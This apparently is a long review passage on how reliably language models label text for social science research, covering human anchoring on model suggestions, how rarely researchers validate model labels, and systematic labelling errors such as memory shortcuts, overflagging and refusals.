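Beck, Lee and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they had 21 social science students label German tweets about government measures against Covid-19. On test tweets, students without suggestions got 71% right, and students with suggestions from a model trained on experts' labels got 91%. But those suggestions were right 97% of the time, and the test tweets came from the same 200 used to train the model. On tweets held out of training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The experiment shows that good suggestions help novices, but we learn less from it about how novices handle bad ones.

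The same students rejected many suggestions on new tweets, and they did not accept more as they went on. They often corrected labels that the model had based on a misleading keyword. For example, it had labeled a tweet about the fashion model Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip as a comment on government policy. One student in another group accepted nearly every suggestion, spending less than a second on each tweet. The researchers sensibly removed that student's labels, but this also removed the clearest case of someone accepting suggestions too readily.

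A model's suggestions may sway people's judgment less when they mainly save mechanical work. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 people to mark and label events in surveillance videos. Suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made people's annotations more alike, but the variety of event labels changed only slightly. The researchers conclude that people mainly used the suggestions as editable starting points for marking when events began and ended, though they do not rule out subtler anchoring in how people interpreted the events.

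### Written reasons and the role of fluency

The anchoring in these studies required very little fluent language. Schroeder and colleagues showed people a list of suggested labels from the codebook, with no explanation or statement of confidence, and people's own labels still shifted sharply toward the suggestions, so good prose cannot explain the shift. The suggestions were fluent only in being tidy and complete, and the experiment did not compare them with untidy ones.

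In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers judge whether statements were true, with and without a model's labels and explanations. Wrong labels misled the crowdworkers, and those who saw the model's output tended to rate statements as truer than they were. But they reported lower confidence when relying on the model led them to make a mistake. Recording reviewers' confidence might therefore help to locate some errors, although Schroeder and colleagues found higher confidence, which is a reason not to rely on this method.

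Researchers can also ask a model to give a reason for each label, and the reasons affect people's judgments too. In an early study, Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, took 795 tweets that an existing dataset classed as implicitly hateful. ChatGPT agreed about 80% of them. For the rest, crowdworkers judged each tweet alone, with ChatGPT's reason for not calling it hateful, or with a human-written statement of its hateful meaning. On a scale from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful), the average scores were:

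| What the crowdworkers saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tweet alone | −0.41 |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's reason | −0.52 |
| Tweet and human-written reason | +0.29 |

Huang and colleagues considered the human reasons less convincing because 0.29 is closer to zero than −0.52. Distance from the starting point seems a better measure of influence, and by that measure the human reasons moved people about six times as far. In a separate test on 100 tweets, however, crowdworkers rated ChatGPT's reasons as clearer, at 5.39 out of 7 against 4.68. The clearer reasons therefore had the smaller effect, which doesn't fit well with the idea that clarity makes reasons persuasive.

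However, the comparison is not a clean test of that idea. ChatGPT's reasons supported what most people already thought, so their views had less room to change, while the human reasons pointed out a meaning that readers might have missed.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible an answer to a common-sense question was. Raters saw arguments by GPT-4o for the answer, against it, or both. Compared with ratings from an earlier study without arguments, an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, and an argument against a right answer lowered its rating by more than a full point. This is worrying for annotation because the arguments swayed people even on common-sense questions, where they hardly need a model's help.

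Ratings of right answers fell even when GPT-4o argued in their favour, by 0.26 on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending an obvious answer as merely "plausible" makes people doubt it. When people saw arguments both for and against an answer, ratings of wrong answers stayed about the same, but ratings of right answers fell by about 0.7.

These studies show that model-written reasons can change people's judgments. But as in the earlier experiments on explanations, nobody compared well-written and badly written versions of the same reason, so we cannot tell whether fluency caused the effect.

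### Showing the model's label after the person decides

If reviewers miss mistakes because they see the model's label first, an obvious remedy is to show it later. The reviewer reads the text and records a label before the software reveals the model's. The reviewer can then revise the first label, and the researcher keeps both versions. Only the first version is safe to use for grading the model, because the model had no influence on it.

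*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, labeled short sentences by what they imply about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. Annotators made their own judgments before seeing any model output. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where the model and the annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

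The model helped find labels that people had missed. The company's older, routine annotations were rarely wrong when they applied a label, but they often found only about half of the sentences that deserved one. For example, annotators had missed the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but the model labelled it correctly. The true rate of omissions was probably much lower than half, because the researchers had deliberately picked sentences on which the model and the annotators disagreed. They had also revised the labelling rules since the original annotation, so some of the apparent omissions may have been correct under the old rules. Gao and colleagues did not compare their procedure with ordinary review, so we do not know how much anchoring it prevented.

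People who make their own judgment before seeing a model's answer can still be swayed by that answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with later estimates they made with AI advice. The later estimates depended on both, with a weight of 0.57 on the expert's own estimate and 0.41 on the AI's. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. The experts moved towards the AI's advice whether it was better or worse than their own estimate. The researchers could measure this shift because they had recorded the experts' first estimates.

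Another problem arises when people reconsider only the cases where they and the model disagree. If the only choices are "hostile" and "not hostile", anyone who changes their label in those cases switches to the model's label. Some of these changes will be corrections, but agreement rises whether or not they are. Posts that the person and the model both got wrong are never rechecked. A researcher can find some of these by also rechecking a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

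*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, addresses anchoring by showing human judges two conflicting outputs instead of one suggestion. The judges have to choose between answers, which is closer to labelling from scratch. But comparing two models' outputs cannot reveal a mistake that both models make. Such mistakes may be common, since in the New York data GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched the labels of people working alone.

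## How often do researchers check the labels a model gives them?

In leading social science journals, researchers report some kind of check for most of the labelling tasks they give to language models, but the checks are often limited, and about one task in six has no reported check. Surveys suggest that many researchers distrust model output in general, but provide much less evidence about what those researchers do with the labels a model gives them.

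### What published papers report

Desai and colleagues provide the most direct count. They screened 2,143 articles published in eight journals between 2022 and September 2025 and kept 27, all of which prompted a model to turn a social concept into a category or a number. Thirteen of the 27 appeared in PNAS, a general science journal, and none appeared in the three sociology journals. The set is small, but it includes every article in those journals that met the criteria.

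The labels usually mattered to the papers' conclusions. Of the 50 tasks, 17 supplied data for the main analysis of a social science question, and another 21 tested whether a model could do a social science task.

The researchers reported no validation for eight tasks, in six papers. Five of those tasks produced measurements for the paper's main study. The researchers reported at least one check for each of the other 42 tasks, but for 28 of them they reported only one kind, usually a comparison with another measure of the same concept.

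Only 30 of the 50 tasks involved a comparison with human annotations or survey answers, and some of these comparisons were weak. For six tasks, the papers did not report how well the human annotators agreed with one another. In one case, humans labeled only 50 of 68,000 posts, so a label that applies to 2% of posts would appear about once in the sample. Researchers also tended to report percent agreement or correlations instead of chance-corrected agreement. Like accuracy in the earlier example, percent agreement can make a model look better than it is when a label is rare.

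Researchers may have checked the labels for some of the eight tasks without reporting it, though readers cannot judge checks they are not told about. The papers clearly leave out some steps that took place, since most do not say how the researchers extracted labels from the model's replies.

### Six kinds of evidence

Desai and colleagues use measurement theory, the study of how to tell whether a number captures a concept, to distinguish six kinds of evidence that labels are valid. Their example is a researcher who uses a model to find out from open-ended survey answers how safe people feel in their neighbourhood.

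| Kind of evidence | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | See whether the share of people who feel unsafe seems reasonable |
| Convergent | Do they match an accepted measure of the same concept? | Compare them with the researchers' own labels for a representative sample |
| Hypothesis | Do they behave as theory predicts? | Test whether feeling safe goes with neighbourhood cohesion in the expected way |
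| Predictive | Do they track outside facts they should be related to? | Compare them with whether the street lamps work |
| Discriminant | Do they measure a related concept instead? | Try the model on answers that criticise the neighbourhood but raise no safety concern |
| Content | Do they cover every part of the concept? | See whether the model picks up traffic danger as well as crime, if the definition includes both |

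Some of these checks are much better than others at revealing a systematic error. Suppose the model treats any complaint about a neighbourhood as a safety concern. The estimated share of people who feel unsafe will be too high, but a researcher who does not know the true share may find it plausible. The labels may still correlate with broken street lamps, because people in run-down areas complain more about everything. The discriminant check would expose the error directly. A comparison with human labels probably would too, if the sample contained enough complaints about things other than safety.

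Face validity is the easiest check and the one tidy output is most likely to pass. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models to rate features of words, warns that even a well-documented program with plausible results can produce useless data because of one small programming error. It recommends always comparing the output with what the researcher expected.

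Convergent evidence can also mislead, because human coders may make the same mistakes as the model. Discriminant and content checks can help reveal these shared mistakes, but researchers must know what the concept includes and excludes to design them. Researchers would have had trouble designing such checks for the 29 tasks where they named a concept without defining it.

### Advice that leaves out validation

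*Large Language Model Hacking*, the replication study mentioned at the start, also reviews 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that test models on annotation tasks or advise on their use. Of these, 85 recommend using models for annotation, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 disregard validation. Only four of the 93 mention that labelling errors can lead to false conclusions in later statistical analysis.

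Researchers must have checked the model's labels in at least 32 of these 48 papers, because 77 of the 93 papers measured annotation quality on real datasets. The complaint is presumably that the 48 papers do not tell readers to do the same check on their own texts. The review therefore measures what papers advise, whereas Desai and colleagues measured what researchers reported doing. But the advice may well affect the practice, because a reader could easily take a good benchmark score as permission to skip validation.

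### What researchers say they do

Surveys of researchers have mostly asked about use and attitudes. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues surveyed 816 published authors between November 2023 and April 2024 for *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024). About 81% had used a language model in their research, but 69% had never used one to clean or analyse data. Fewer than 2% of the people invited clicked through to the survey, so respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. One respondent feared a flood of papers that "read somewhat fluently" but are wrong in the details.

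Sociologists were wary too. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 433 authors from sociology journals in the first half of 2025, and only 4.5% agreed that generative AI's output can be trusted. Those who used it did so mainly to save time and out of curiosity. One respondent treated it as "an inexperienced, mediocre RA" (research assistant) and gave it only simple work that was easy to check.

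This distrust is hard to reconcile with the idea that fluent output has led researchers to trust models. But someone can distrust models in general and still accept a particular column of labels, especially near a deadline. The sceptics may also not be the people using models to label data. Only about 22% of the computational researchers in this survey, and 14% of the others, used generative AI for analysis of any kind.

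A survey about code gives a better idea of how researchers check AI output. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed accounts from 506 researchers, most of them at American universities. Each described one occasion when they had used AI for a programming task and how they decided whether the result was acceptable.

| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
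|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used a suite of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or another expert | 2.0% |

Running code mainly shows that it does not crash. The equivalent check for annotation is confirming that every row contains a permitted label. The accounts were short and written from memory, so researchers probably check more often than the accounts indicate.

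The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably associated with the checks they mentioned. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task without it. If the same is true of annotation, a researcher's feeling that the labels are fine is weak evidence of how well they have been checked.

At least one researcher has described something like the effect of fluency. In interviews for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), several scientists said they read generated code line by line. Another, when asked why he had used a function that ChatGPT suggested, said that "it gave a good paragraph about it". This is only one person's remark, but it is what the fluency hypothesis predicts.

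### Illusions of understanding

The best-known argument that AI could mislead scientists in this way is *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024), by an anthropologist and a psychologist. It starts from the fact that nobody can understand everything, so scientists have to rely on other people's expertise. People often mistake knowledge they can consult for knowledge they have. For example, people who search the internet for explanations tend to overestimate what they know.

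Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are beginning to trust AI tools in the same way. The tools seem more objective than people and able to overcome human limits on time and attention. Their output also tends to be simple, broad and quantitative, and people find explanations with these qualities satisfying whether or not they deepen understanding.

They describe three illusions that could follow:

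- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, perhaps because a model predicts it with 97% accuracy.
- They may mistake the hypotheses that AI can test for all the hypotheses worth testing.
- They may believe that a tool has no point of view, when it carries those of its developers and training data.

The third illusion matters most for annotation. Building a measurement tool involves many judgments, and Messeri and Crockett write that these "disappear behind the objective sheen of a quantitative model". Someone who receives a column of ones and zeros for hostility cannot see whether the model counted sarcasm as hostile.

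This differs somewhat from the fluency explanation. The reassurance comes from numbers and apparent neutrality, which a model could provide without writing well, so this explanation fits one-word labels better than a theory about persuasive prose does. But the experiments that Messeri and Crockett cite mostly involved members of the public and students, and none of those described here tested whether scientists check AI output less because they feel they understand it. Messeri and Crockett also consider the risks low for routine tasks and for work that researchers could do themselves.

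*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) points out that institutions can accept a formally complete text as a research achievement even if nobody has illusions about the model that wrote it. For annotation, this would mean that a journal could publish unchecked labels even though the researchers, reviewers and editors all knew that models make mistakes.

Stuart is more optimistic in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, arguing that AI can increase scientists' understanding when they use it to build their own skills. A researcher arguably builds skills by labeling a few hundred posts, comparing those labels with the model's and then rewriting the codebook, but does not build them by just downloading the model's labels.

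Messeri and Crockett also worry that AI will push scientists towards the same methods and questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) provides some evidence of this narrowing. It found that research using AI covered 4.63% less topical ground than other research. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated scientific communities and found that the harm depended on the tool's design. AI that gave everyone the same advice helped only when scientists used it moderately and could split their problem into fairly separate parts, while AI that tailored its advice to each team helped under a much wider range of conditions. A shared model used with a standard prompt is close to AI that gives everyone the same advice, and its errors would recur across studies, although neither paper's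 result is about checking.

### Does weak checking point to fluency?

None of the studies discussed so far varied the polish of a model's labels and measured which errors trained researchers caught. Weak checking alone does not show that polish hides errors, because more ordinary causes such as cost would also produce it, and some details in the review by Desai and colleagues support those explanations.

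In one paper, researchers had a model label headlines for four concepts and validated only the labels for the concept most central to their question. All four sets of labels were presumably about equally tidy, so fluency can hardly explain why they checked only one. Desai and colleagues suggest that it was a matter of priority. Checking takes time, and saving time is a main reason researchers use these tools.

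Researchers also skip checks on tools that write no prose at all. In eight tasks, they judged the model against an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, a program that counts words from preset lists. In six of the eight, they did not test that tool on their own texts. By contrast, researchers who had built or customised a tool for the comparison validated it in all seven such tasks. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people check what they have made themselves and trust what arrives ready-made with a good reputation. (LIWC's output is as neat as a language model's, so tidy formatting could still play some part.)

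Desai and colleagues found that researchers mostly justified their choice of language model by citing its reputation or recent studies of its performance. One team chose its model as "the most widely used and often best-performing LLM available". These are sensible reasons to try a model, but they are a poor substitute for checking its labels on one's own task.

Fluency may still contribute, and some researchers take precautions against it. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a machine learning paper written almost entirely by AI, describes the danger of "closure failure", in which a manuscript presents a claim as settled before anyone has verified it. The researchers inspected the proofs and experimental logs by hand, and told the AI system to weaken or remove claims with incomplete support.

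A lack of norms is probably also a large part of the explanation, though norms are starting to develop. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells researchers to plan human validation early and to justify any use of a model in place of human annotators. A reporting checklist that accompanies *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes questions about how researchers selected the outputs they reviewed, and whether people annotated the outputs independently or merely approved or edited them afterwards. This difference matters because a model scores much higher when it is compared with annotations from people who have seen its labels, as the experiment on suggested labels showed.

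## What systematic errors do language models make when they label text?

Skipping a check can do harm because language models often make systematic errors, many of which look like competent labelling. A model may apply a different definition from the researcher's, add facts that are not in the text, or favour more cautious or neutral labels. It may also treat some speakers differently from others, or return no label for the most extreme texts.

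### Labels that follow the model's own definition

Researchers who study protest do not agree on what a protest is. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) compare the codebooks of four projects. One project, ACE, counts riots as protests. Another, ACLED, excludes events where the protesters are violent and requires at least three participants. The correct label for the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" can therefore depend on the codebook.

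Researchers who hire people to label text soon learn that their definition is incomplete, because the annotators ask whether strikes count or how many people make a protest. A model given only the word "protest" will label every article, and the researcher may not notice the gap. The labels look right because each fits some reasonable definition, though perhaps not the researcher's. Halterman and Keith call this a silent failure and distinguish it from a scoring error, where the codebook settles the case and the annotator misapplies it.

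A full codebook helps, but the model may still not follow it. An earlier paper, *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025), tested small open models on three political science codebooks. One model, Mistral-7B, labelled a manifesto passage about education funding as support for welfare or education, although the codebook said that the welfare category excludes education. It also labelled an article "rally", a word in the article's first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

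The same model scored an F1 of 0.53 with the complete codebook for political violence in Pakistan, 0.20 with only the label names and their one-sentence definitions, and 0.29 with the names alone. This is one model on one codebook, but it suggests that the model relied heavily on what the names ordinarily mean. A researcher skimming the results would also rely on those ordinary meanings, and so would see little wrong with the labels.

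*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding scheme in which the ordinary meaning of words is a poor guide to the correct label. Announcing a hunger strike against the security forces is labelled "threaten", carrying it out is labelled "protest", and ending it after negotiations is labelled "yield", which counts as cooperation. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average F1 over 15 categories rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases.

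The researchers then reversed only the order of the codebook's entries. On a subset of 312 examples, 21.2% of the labels changed, but accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625. Two runs can thus have almost the same accuracy but label about a fifth of the texts differently. The researchers also attached the label names to the wrong definitions, to test whether the models followed the names or the definitions. The models scored below 0.2 against the new definitions. That result is harder to interpret, because parts of the prompt still used the old names and so contradicted the new ones.

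Concepts that people argue about online may be especially hard to redefine for a model. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on datasets that define toxic, hateful or offensive language differently. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their plain account of the same research, gives the example "you are awful at this". This comment may be toxic under an online game's rules, because it insults another player, but it is not hate speech, because it does not target a protected group.

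The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and measured how close the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Adding definitions, examples or automatic prompt improvements corrected only 34.8% of the labels that models got wrong when given just the task's name. A coin toss would have corrected half of these errors, but it would also have made half of the correct labels wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the datasets' own labels, or ambiguous texts on which people also disagree.

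Definitions did affect the models' labels, however. When Casanova and colleagues deliberately gave the models a definition from another dataset, they labeled less text as toxic if the definition was narrower and more if it was broader. The models' reported confidence stayed about the same with the right definition, the wrong one or none. A researcher who rechecks only low-confidence labels would therefore probably miss a mismatch between the definition and the task.

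### Facts that the text does not contain

A model can also apply the right definition to the wrong evidence. Suppose a codebook asks for the occupation that a text states or implies, and the text says only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. The correct label is "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, labelled the occupation as entertainment. The famous Sheryl Crow is a singer, but the variable was supposed to measure only what the text states or implies.

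Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, call this a memory shortcut. They tested three current commercial models for it in October 2026, using the names of 995 public figures with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. For each figure they wrote short invented texts about an ordinary person with that name. They then put up to four control names into exactly the same texts:

- a name with the same first name
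- a name with the same surname
- a near miss, one small spelling change away from the full name
- a synthetic name, unrelated to the figure's but matched on region and gender

The texts were identical except for the name, so a difference between the model's answers for the famous name and for its controls must come from what the model has learned about the famous person. The models were instructed to use only information that the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise.

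Some texts contradicted the famous person's biography, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. For these texts, none of the three models ever replaced a stated fact with one from the real biography. Other texts omitted such details and said only, for example, that the person had joined a community choir. For those, the table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the famous person's real details with the famous name than with the synthetic name.

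| Model | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |

When the researchers asked about the names directly, the three models recognised between 93% and 99% of the public figures, so unfamiliarity with the names does not explain the zeros from Claude and Gemini.

Luna supplied 359 of these unsupported labels, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous namesake. This makes the error very hard to see, because a researcher who checked the labels against an encyclopedia would find almost all of them correct. Even a comparison with human labels could miss the problem, since a human coder who recognised the name might add the same fact without noticing. A random validation sample would also contain few texts that are about a famous person but omit the fact being labelled.

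The error is also differential because it varies with fame. For occupation, the gap was 30.7 points for people who had held the public's attention throughout the year and 7.3 points for people whose page views had spiked in a single month. If a researcher used Luna to test whether news reports say more about the backgrounds of party leaders than of local councillors, Luna would add details to the reports on leaders, and part of the measured difference would come from the model.

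Urging Luna to be accurate made its labeling worse. Its gap for occupation rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points when Wang and Song added a warning that experts would check the labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". Promising a bonus for every specific label raised the gap to 29.3. The warning probably backfired because it did not define accuracy, and the remembered occupations were nearly all accurate as facts about the world. The gaps for Claude and Gemini stayed at or very near zero under both instructions.

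Two simple safeguards cut Luna's memory shortcuts to zero. One was a sentence reminding the model that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The other was masking, which replaces every name with a neutral placeholder. Neither safeguard reduced accuracy on occupation, age or country when the text contained the answer.

Their drawbacks showed up mainly in the labels for gender. On texts whose pronouns made the person's gender clear, the reminder cut Luna's accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7%, partly because the model answered "cannot determine" more often. Masking raised accuracy on the same texts to 100% for all three models, since the name could no longer interfere with the pronouns. But masking depends on software that finds names reliably, and it removes information that some studies need, such as who the text is about.

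Names also led to errors unrelated to fame. When a name was the only clue to gender, all three models sometimes guessed from it instead of answering "cannot determine". Luna gave that correct answer 67.7% of the time, Claude 86.3% and Gemini 93.4%. A name like Sheryl arguably does imply a gender, so the codebook should specify whether names count as evidence.

A researcher can combine the two versions by labelling a batch of texts with and without names and checking where the labels differ. This check flagged 12.5% of Luna's items and 1.6% of Gemini's, and it raised false alarms on at most 1% of the texts that did contain the answer. It doubles the number of requests to the model, so it makes most sense on a sample.

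The experiment used very short invented texts, and real documents are longer and usually include more information about the people in them. We do not know how often a real collection lacks information about someone famous. The figures for Luna may also be too low, because the researchers counted a label as a shortcut only if it exactly matched the famous person's record.

### Leniency, overflagging and the pull of neutral labels

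Training models to be harmless and polite may affect how readily they call something hateful. Kotte tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each on six tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and attitudes to abortion. One of them, Zephyr, estimated the amount of hate speech exactly right because its errors in the two directions cancelled out, which did not happen with the other two models.

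| Share of tweets labelled | Reference labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.0% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Against abortion | 67.5% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of non-hateful tweets as hateful, and Qwen 53.3%. On offensive language, Zephyr tended to make the opposite error, missing 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagging only 3.1% of the rest. Kotte calls Zephyr's pattern leniency and Mistral and Qwen's overcorrection. A researcher who switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a project could see a sudden rise in measured hate speech caused entirely by the switch.

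All three models labeled too few of the abortion tweets "against", which made a mostly opposed set of tweets look fairly divided. They also used "none", the label for tweets that take no position, too often. Each of these "none" labels may seem reasonable on its own, because "none" looks like the careful choice when a tweet does not state its position outright. Comparing the three models' labels with one another would not have exposed this error, because all three made it.

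Changing the prompt did not reliably fix these errors. Telling Mistral to care about safety and fairness lowered its share of "against" labels on abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the true share. Letting it reason briefly before answering raised the share to 53.9%, which was closer, but the same instruction made Qwen less accurate.

The comparison cannot show whether safety training caused these errors, as Kotte's term "alignment-sensitive" suggests, because the three models differ in their original training data as well as in their later training. The prompts also asked for a hate speech label without defining the term, so some of the overflagging could come from a broader idea of hate speech than the dataset's instead of from excessive caution.

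These models are also small, and the abortion result comes from 280 tweets about one topic. Kotte does not claim that larger commercial models have the same error rates. Researchers probably still need to count missed cases and false alarms separately for whichever model they use.

### Errors linked to the speaker or the subject

When a study compares groups of people, the most damaging labelling errors are those that vary with who is speaking. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found that models' mistakes in labelling interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh were not random with respect to the interviewees' characteristics. These differential errors could distort any comparison between groups of interviewees. Each label could still look plausible, and the pattern appears only when someone compares error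 rates across groups.

Ashwin and colleagues found that simpler models trained on careful human annotations had less error and less bias than the language models. They argue that a researcher needs some good human annotations anyway, to check whether a language model is biased, and might as well use them to train a model for the task. That was sensible advice in 2023, but language models have improved a great deal since. The comparison might have a different result now, though a researcher would still need the human annotations to find out.

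Human coders make errors of this kind too. In a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, coders rated political statements with different Austrian party names attached. They were more likely to rate a statement positively when it was attributed to the Greens, and negatively when it was attributed to the far-right FPÖ. The names of the two centrist parties made no difference. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) adapts the experiment to language models. Each model labels the same 200 statements five times, once with each of four party names and once with none. Only the party name changes, so if the labels shift consistently with it, the name is the cause. Anyone studying politicians' posts could run this test in an afternoon without human labels.

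Wang and Song ran a similar test on the 2026 models, using famous names instead of parties. They asked the models to rate job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based on short notes that mentioned only hobbies. Giving the applicant a famous person's name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from only 1.08. Luna's rose by 0.22, but the increase was not statistically significant in the part of the sample the researchers had held back to confirm their findings. Claude gave almost every applicant a 5.

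So a famous name still affected a judgment by Gemini, even though Gemini never added a remembered occupation, age or country. Ratings may be more susceptible to this than factual labels, because the rating prompt had no "cannot determine" option. An irrelevant sentence saying that the applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport also changed Luna's ratings, raising them by 0.19 points on sparse notes and lowering them by 0.25 on detailed notes. Because the error changed direction with the type of notes, a researcher could not remove it by subtracting a constant.

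The subject of a text can cause similar labelling errors. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares human and model labels for political news articles to measure how strongly an article's tone towards a topic is related to the ideology annotators see in it. On strongly partisan topics, the models and the human annotators agreed on the direction of the relationship, but models given only instructions overstated its strength. In one group of articles about elections, these models' labels showed a relationship that was absent from the human labels, probably because the models treated words common in election coverage as signs of ideology.

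This shortcut usually gives the right answer, which makes it harder to notice. It would fail on a balanced article whose tone differs from its position, or on a topic that had become less partisan. Training the models on human labels reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it.

### Refusals and missing labels

When a model refuses to label a text or a content filter blocks it, the missing label is visible in the raw replies, but not after a researcher deletes the row or reruns the model.

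Suppose the model refuses to label some of the politicians' posts, 15% of the 2,000 hostile ones and 1% of the 8,000 others, but labels the rest correctly. Deleting the refused posts removes 300 hostile posts and 80 others, which lowers the hostile share from 20% to 17.7% (1,700 / 9,620). Checking the remaining labels would not reveal this error, because they are all correct.

If one party's hostile posts contain more slurs than the other's, the model may refuse to label more of them, and deleting the refused posts would make that party look more civil than it is. Rerunning the model until it answers keeps the posts in the dataset, but the resulting labels may be little better than guesses.

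Refusals do not always cause harm. Desai and colleagues found two papers that examined them. In one, the refusals seemed to reflect texts with an unclear signal or none at all, and in the other, removing them did not change the overall results. As Desai and colleagues point out, these findings may not hold for other topics, and they could easily fail for a collection of hostile posts.

Replies that the software cannot read raise the same problem. On one of their two datasets, where the labels were "conflict" and "cooperation", He and colleagues counted such replies as "conflict". This rule is workable for scoring a model, but in a study of international relations it would record an act as hostile whenever the model's reply was unreadable.

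The remedy takes fairly little work. The researcher records every refusal, counts refusals separately for each group in the study, and labels the refused posts by hand, which in the example means reading 380 posts. Even without reading them, the researcher can calculate limits on the share of hostile posts. It would be 17.0% if none of the refused posts were hostile and 20.8% if all of them were.

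### Which errors remain in the models of 2026?

Newer models seem to have largely stopped overriding what a text plainly states. Wang and Song cite a 2021 study in which question-answering systems sometimes gave a remembered answer that contradicted the text. The three 2026 models they tested did so in at most 0.1% of cases, even when the prompt offered rewards for specific labels. When a text only hinted that a famous person had a different occupation from their real one, Claude still misread it about 6% of the time, but those mistakes were not biased towards the real occupation.

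Two of the three models never filled in missing occupations, ages or countries from memory, so this error now varies by model. All three still guessed gender from names, and two of them gave higher ratings to applicants with famous names.

Much of the research on codebook departures, leniency and overflagging tested small or older models. Several papers from 2026 tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The toxicity study tested nine models, including much larger ones, but none from after early 2025. Current commercial models probably follow a codebook more closely, and Halterman and Keith expected newer models to quickly surpass their 2025 results. Small models are still relevant because researchers can run them on their own computers and repeat the analysis later with exactly the same model.

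Greater accuracy does not solve the problem of an undefined concept, because the instructions still don't specify which of four meanings of "protest" the researcher intends. A model could point out that the instructions are unclear, but it has little opportunity to do so when the prompt allows only a label. A researcher could allow the answer "the rules do not settle this" on a first batch of texts and use the replies to improve the codebook. Halterman and Keith see some promise in using models to find such borderline cases, but they leave open whether this would make researchers too confident that their codebooks are complete.

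## How far can labelling errors change a study's findings?

The harm labelling errors do to a study depends more on which texts they affect than on how many there are. Errors that affect the compared groups equally shrink a real difference between them. If one group is affected more than another, the errors can create a difference, hide one or reverse its direction.

### A false gap between two parties

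A model can label a post "hostile" because the post is hostile and the model has caught it, or because the post is civil and the model has wrongly flagged it. The share of posts that the model labels hostile, the observed rate, is therefore:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Recall is the share of hostile posts the model finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of civil posts it flags as hostile. For the politicians' 10,000 posts, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26, the same 26% as before.

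Suppose that 5,000 of these posts come from each of two parties, and that 20% of each party's posts are hostile. The model correctly flags the same share of hostile posts from each party, but it wrongly flags more civil posts from Party B than from Party A, perhaps because Party B's politicians write more bluntly.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| True hostile share | 20% | 20% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
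| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Hostile posts found | 900 | 900 |
| Civil posts wrongly flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Observed hostile share | 22% | 30% |

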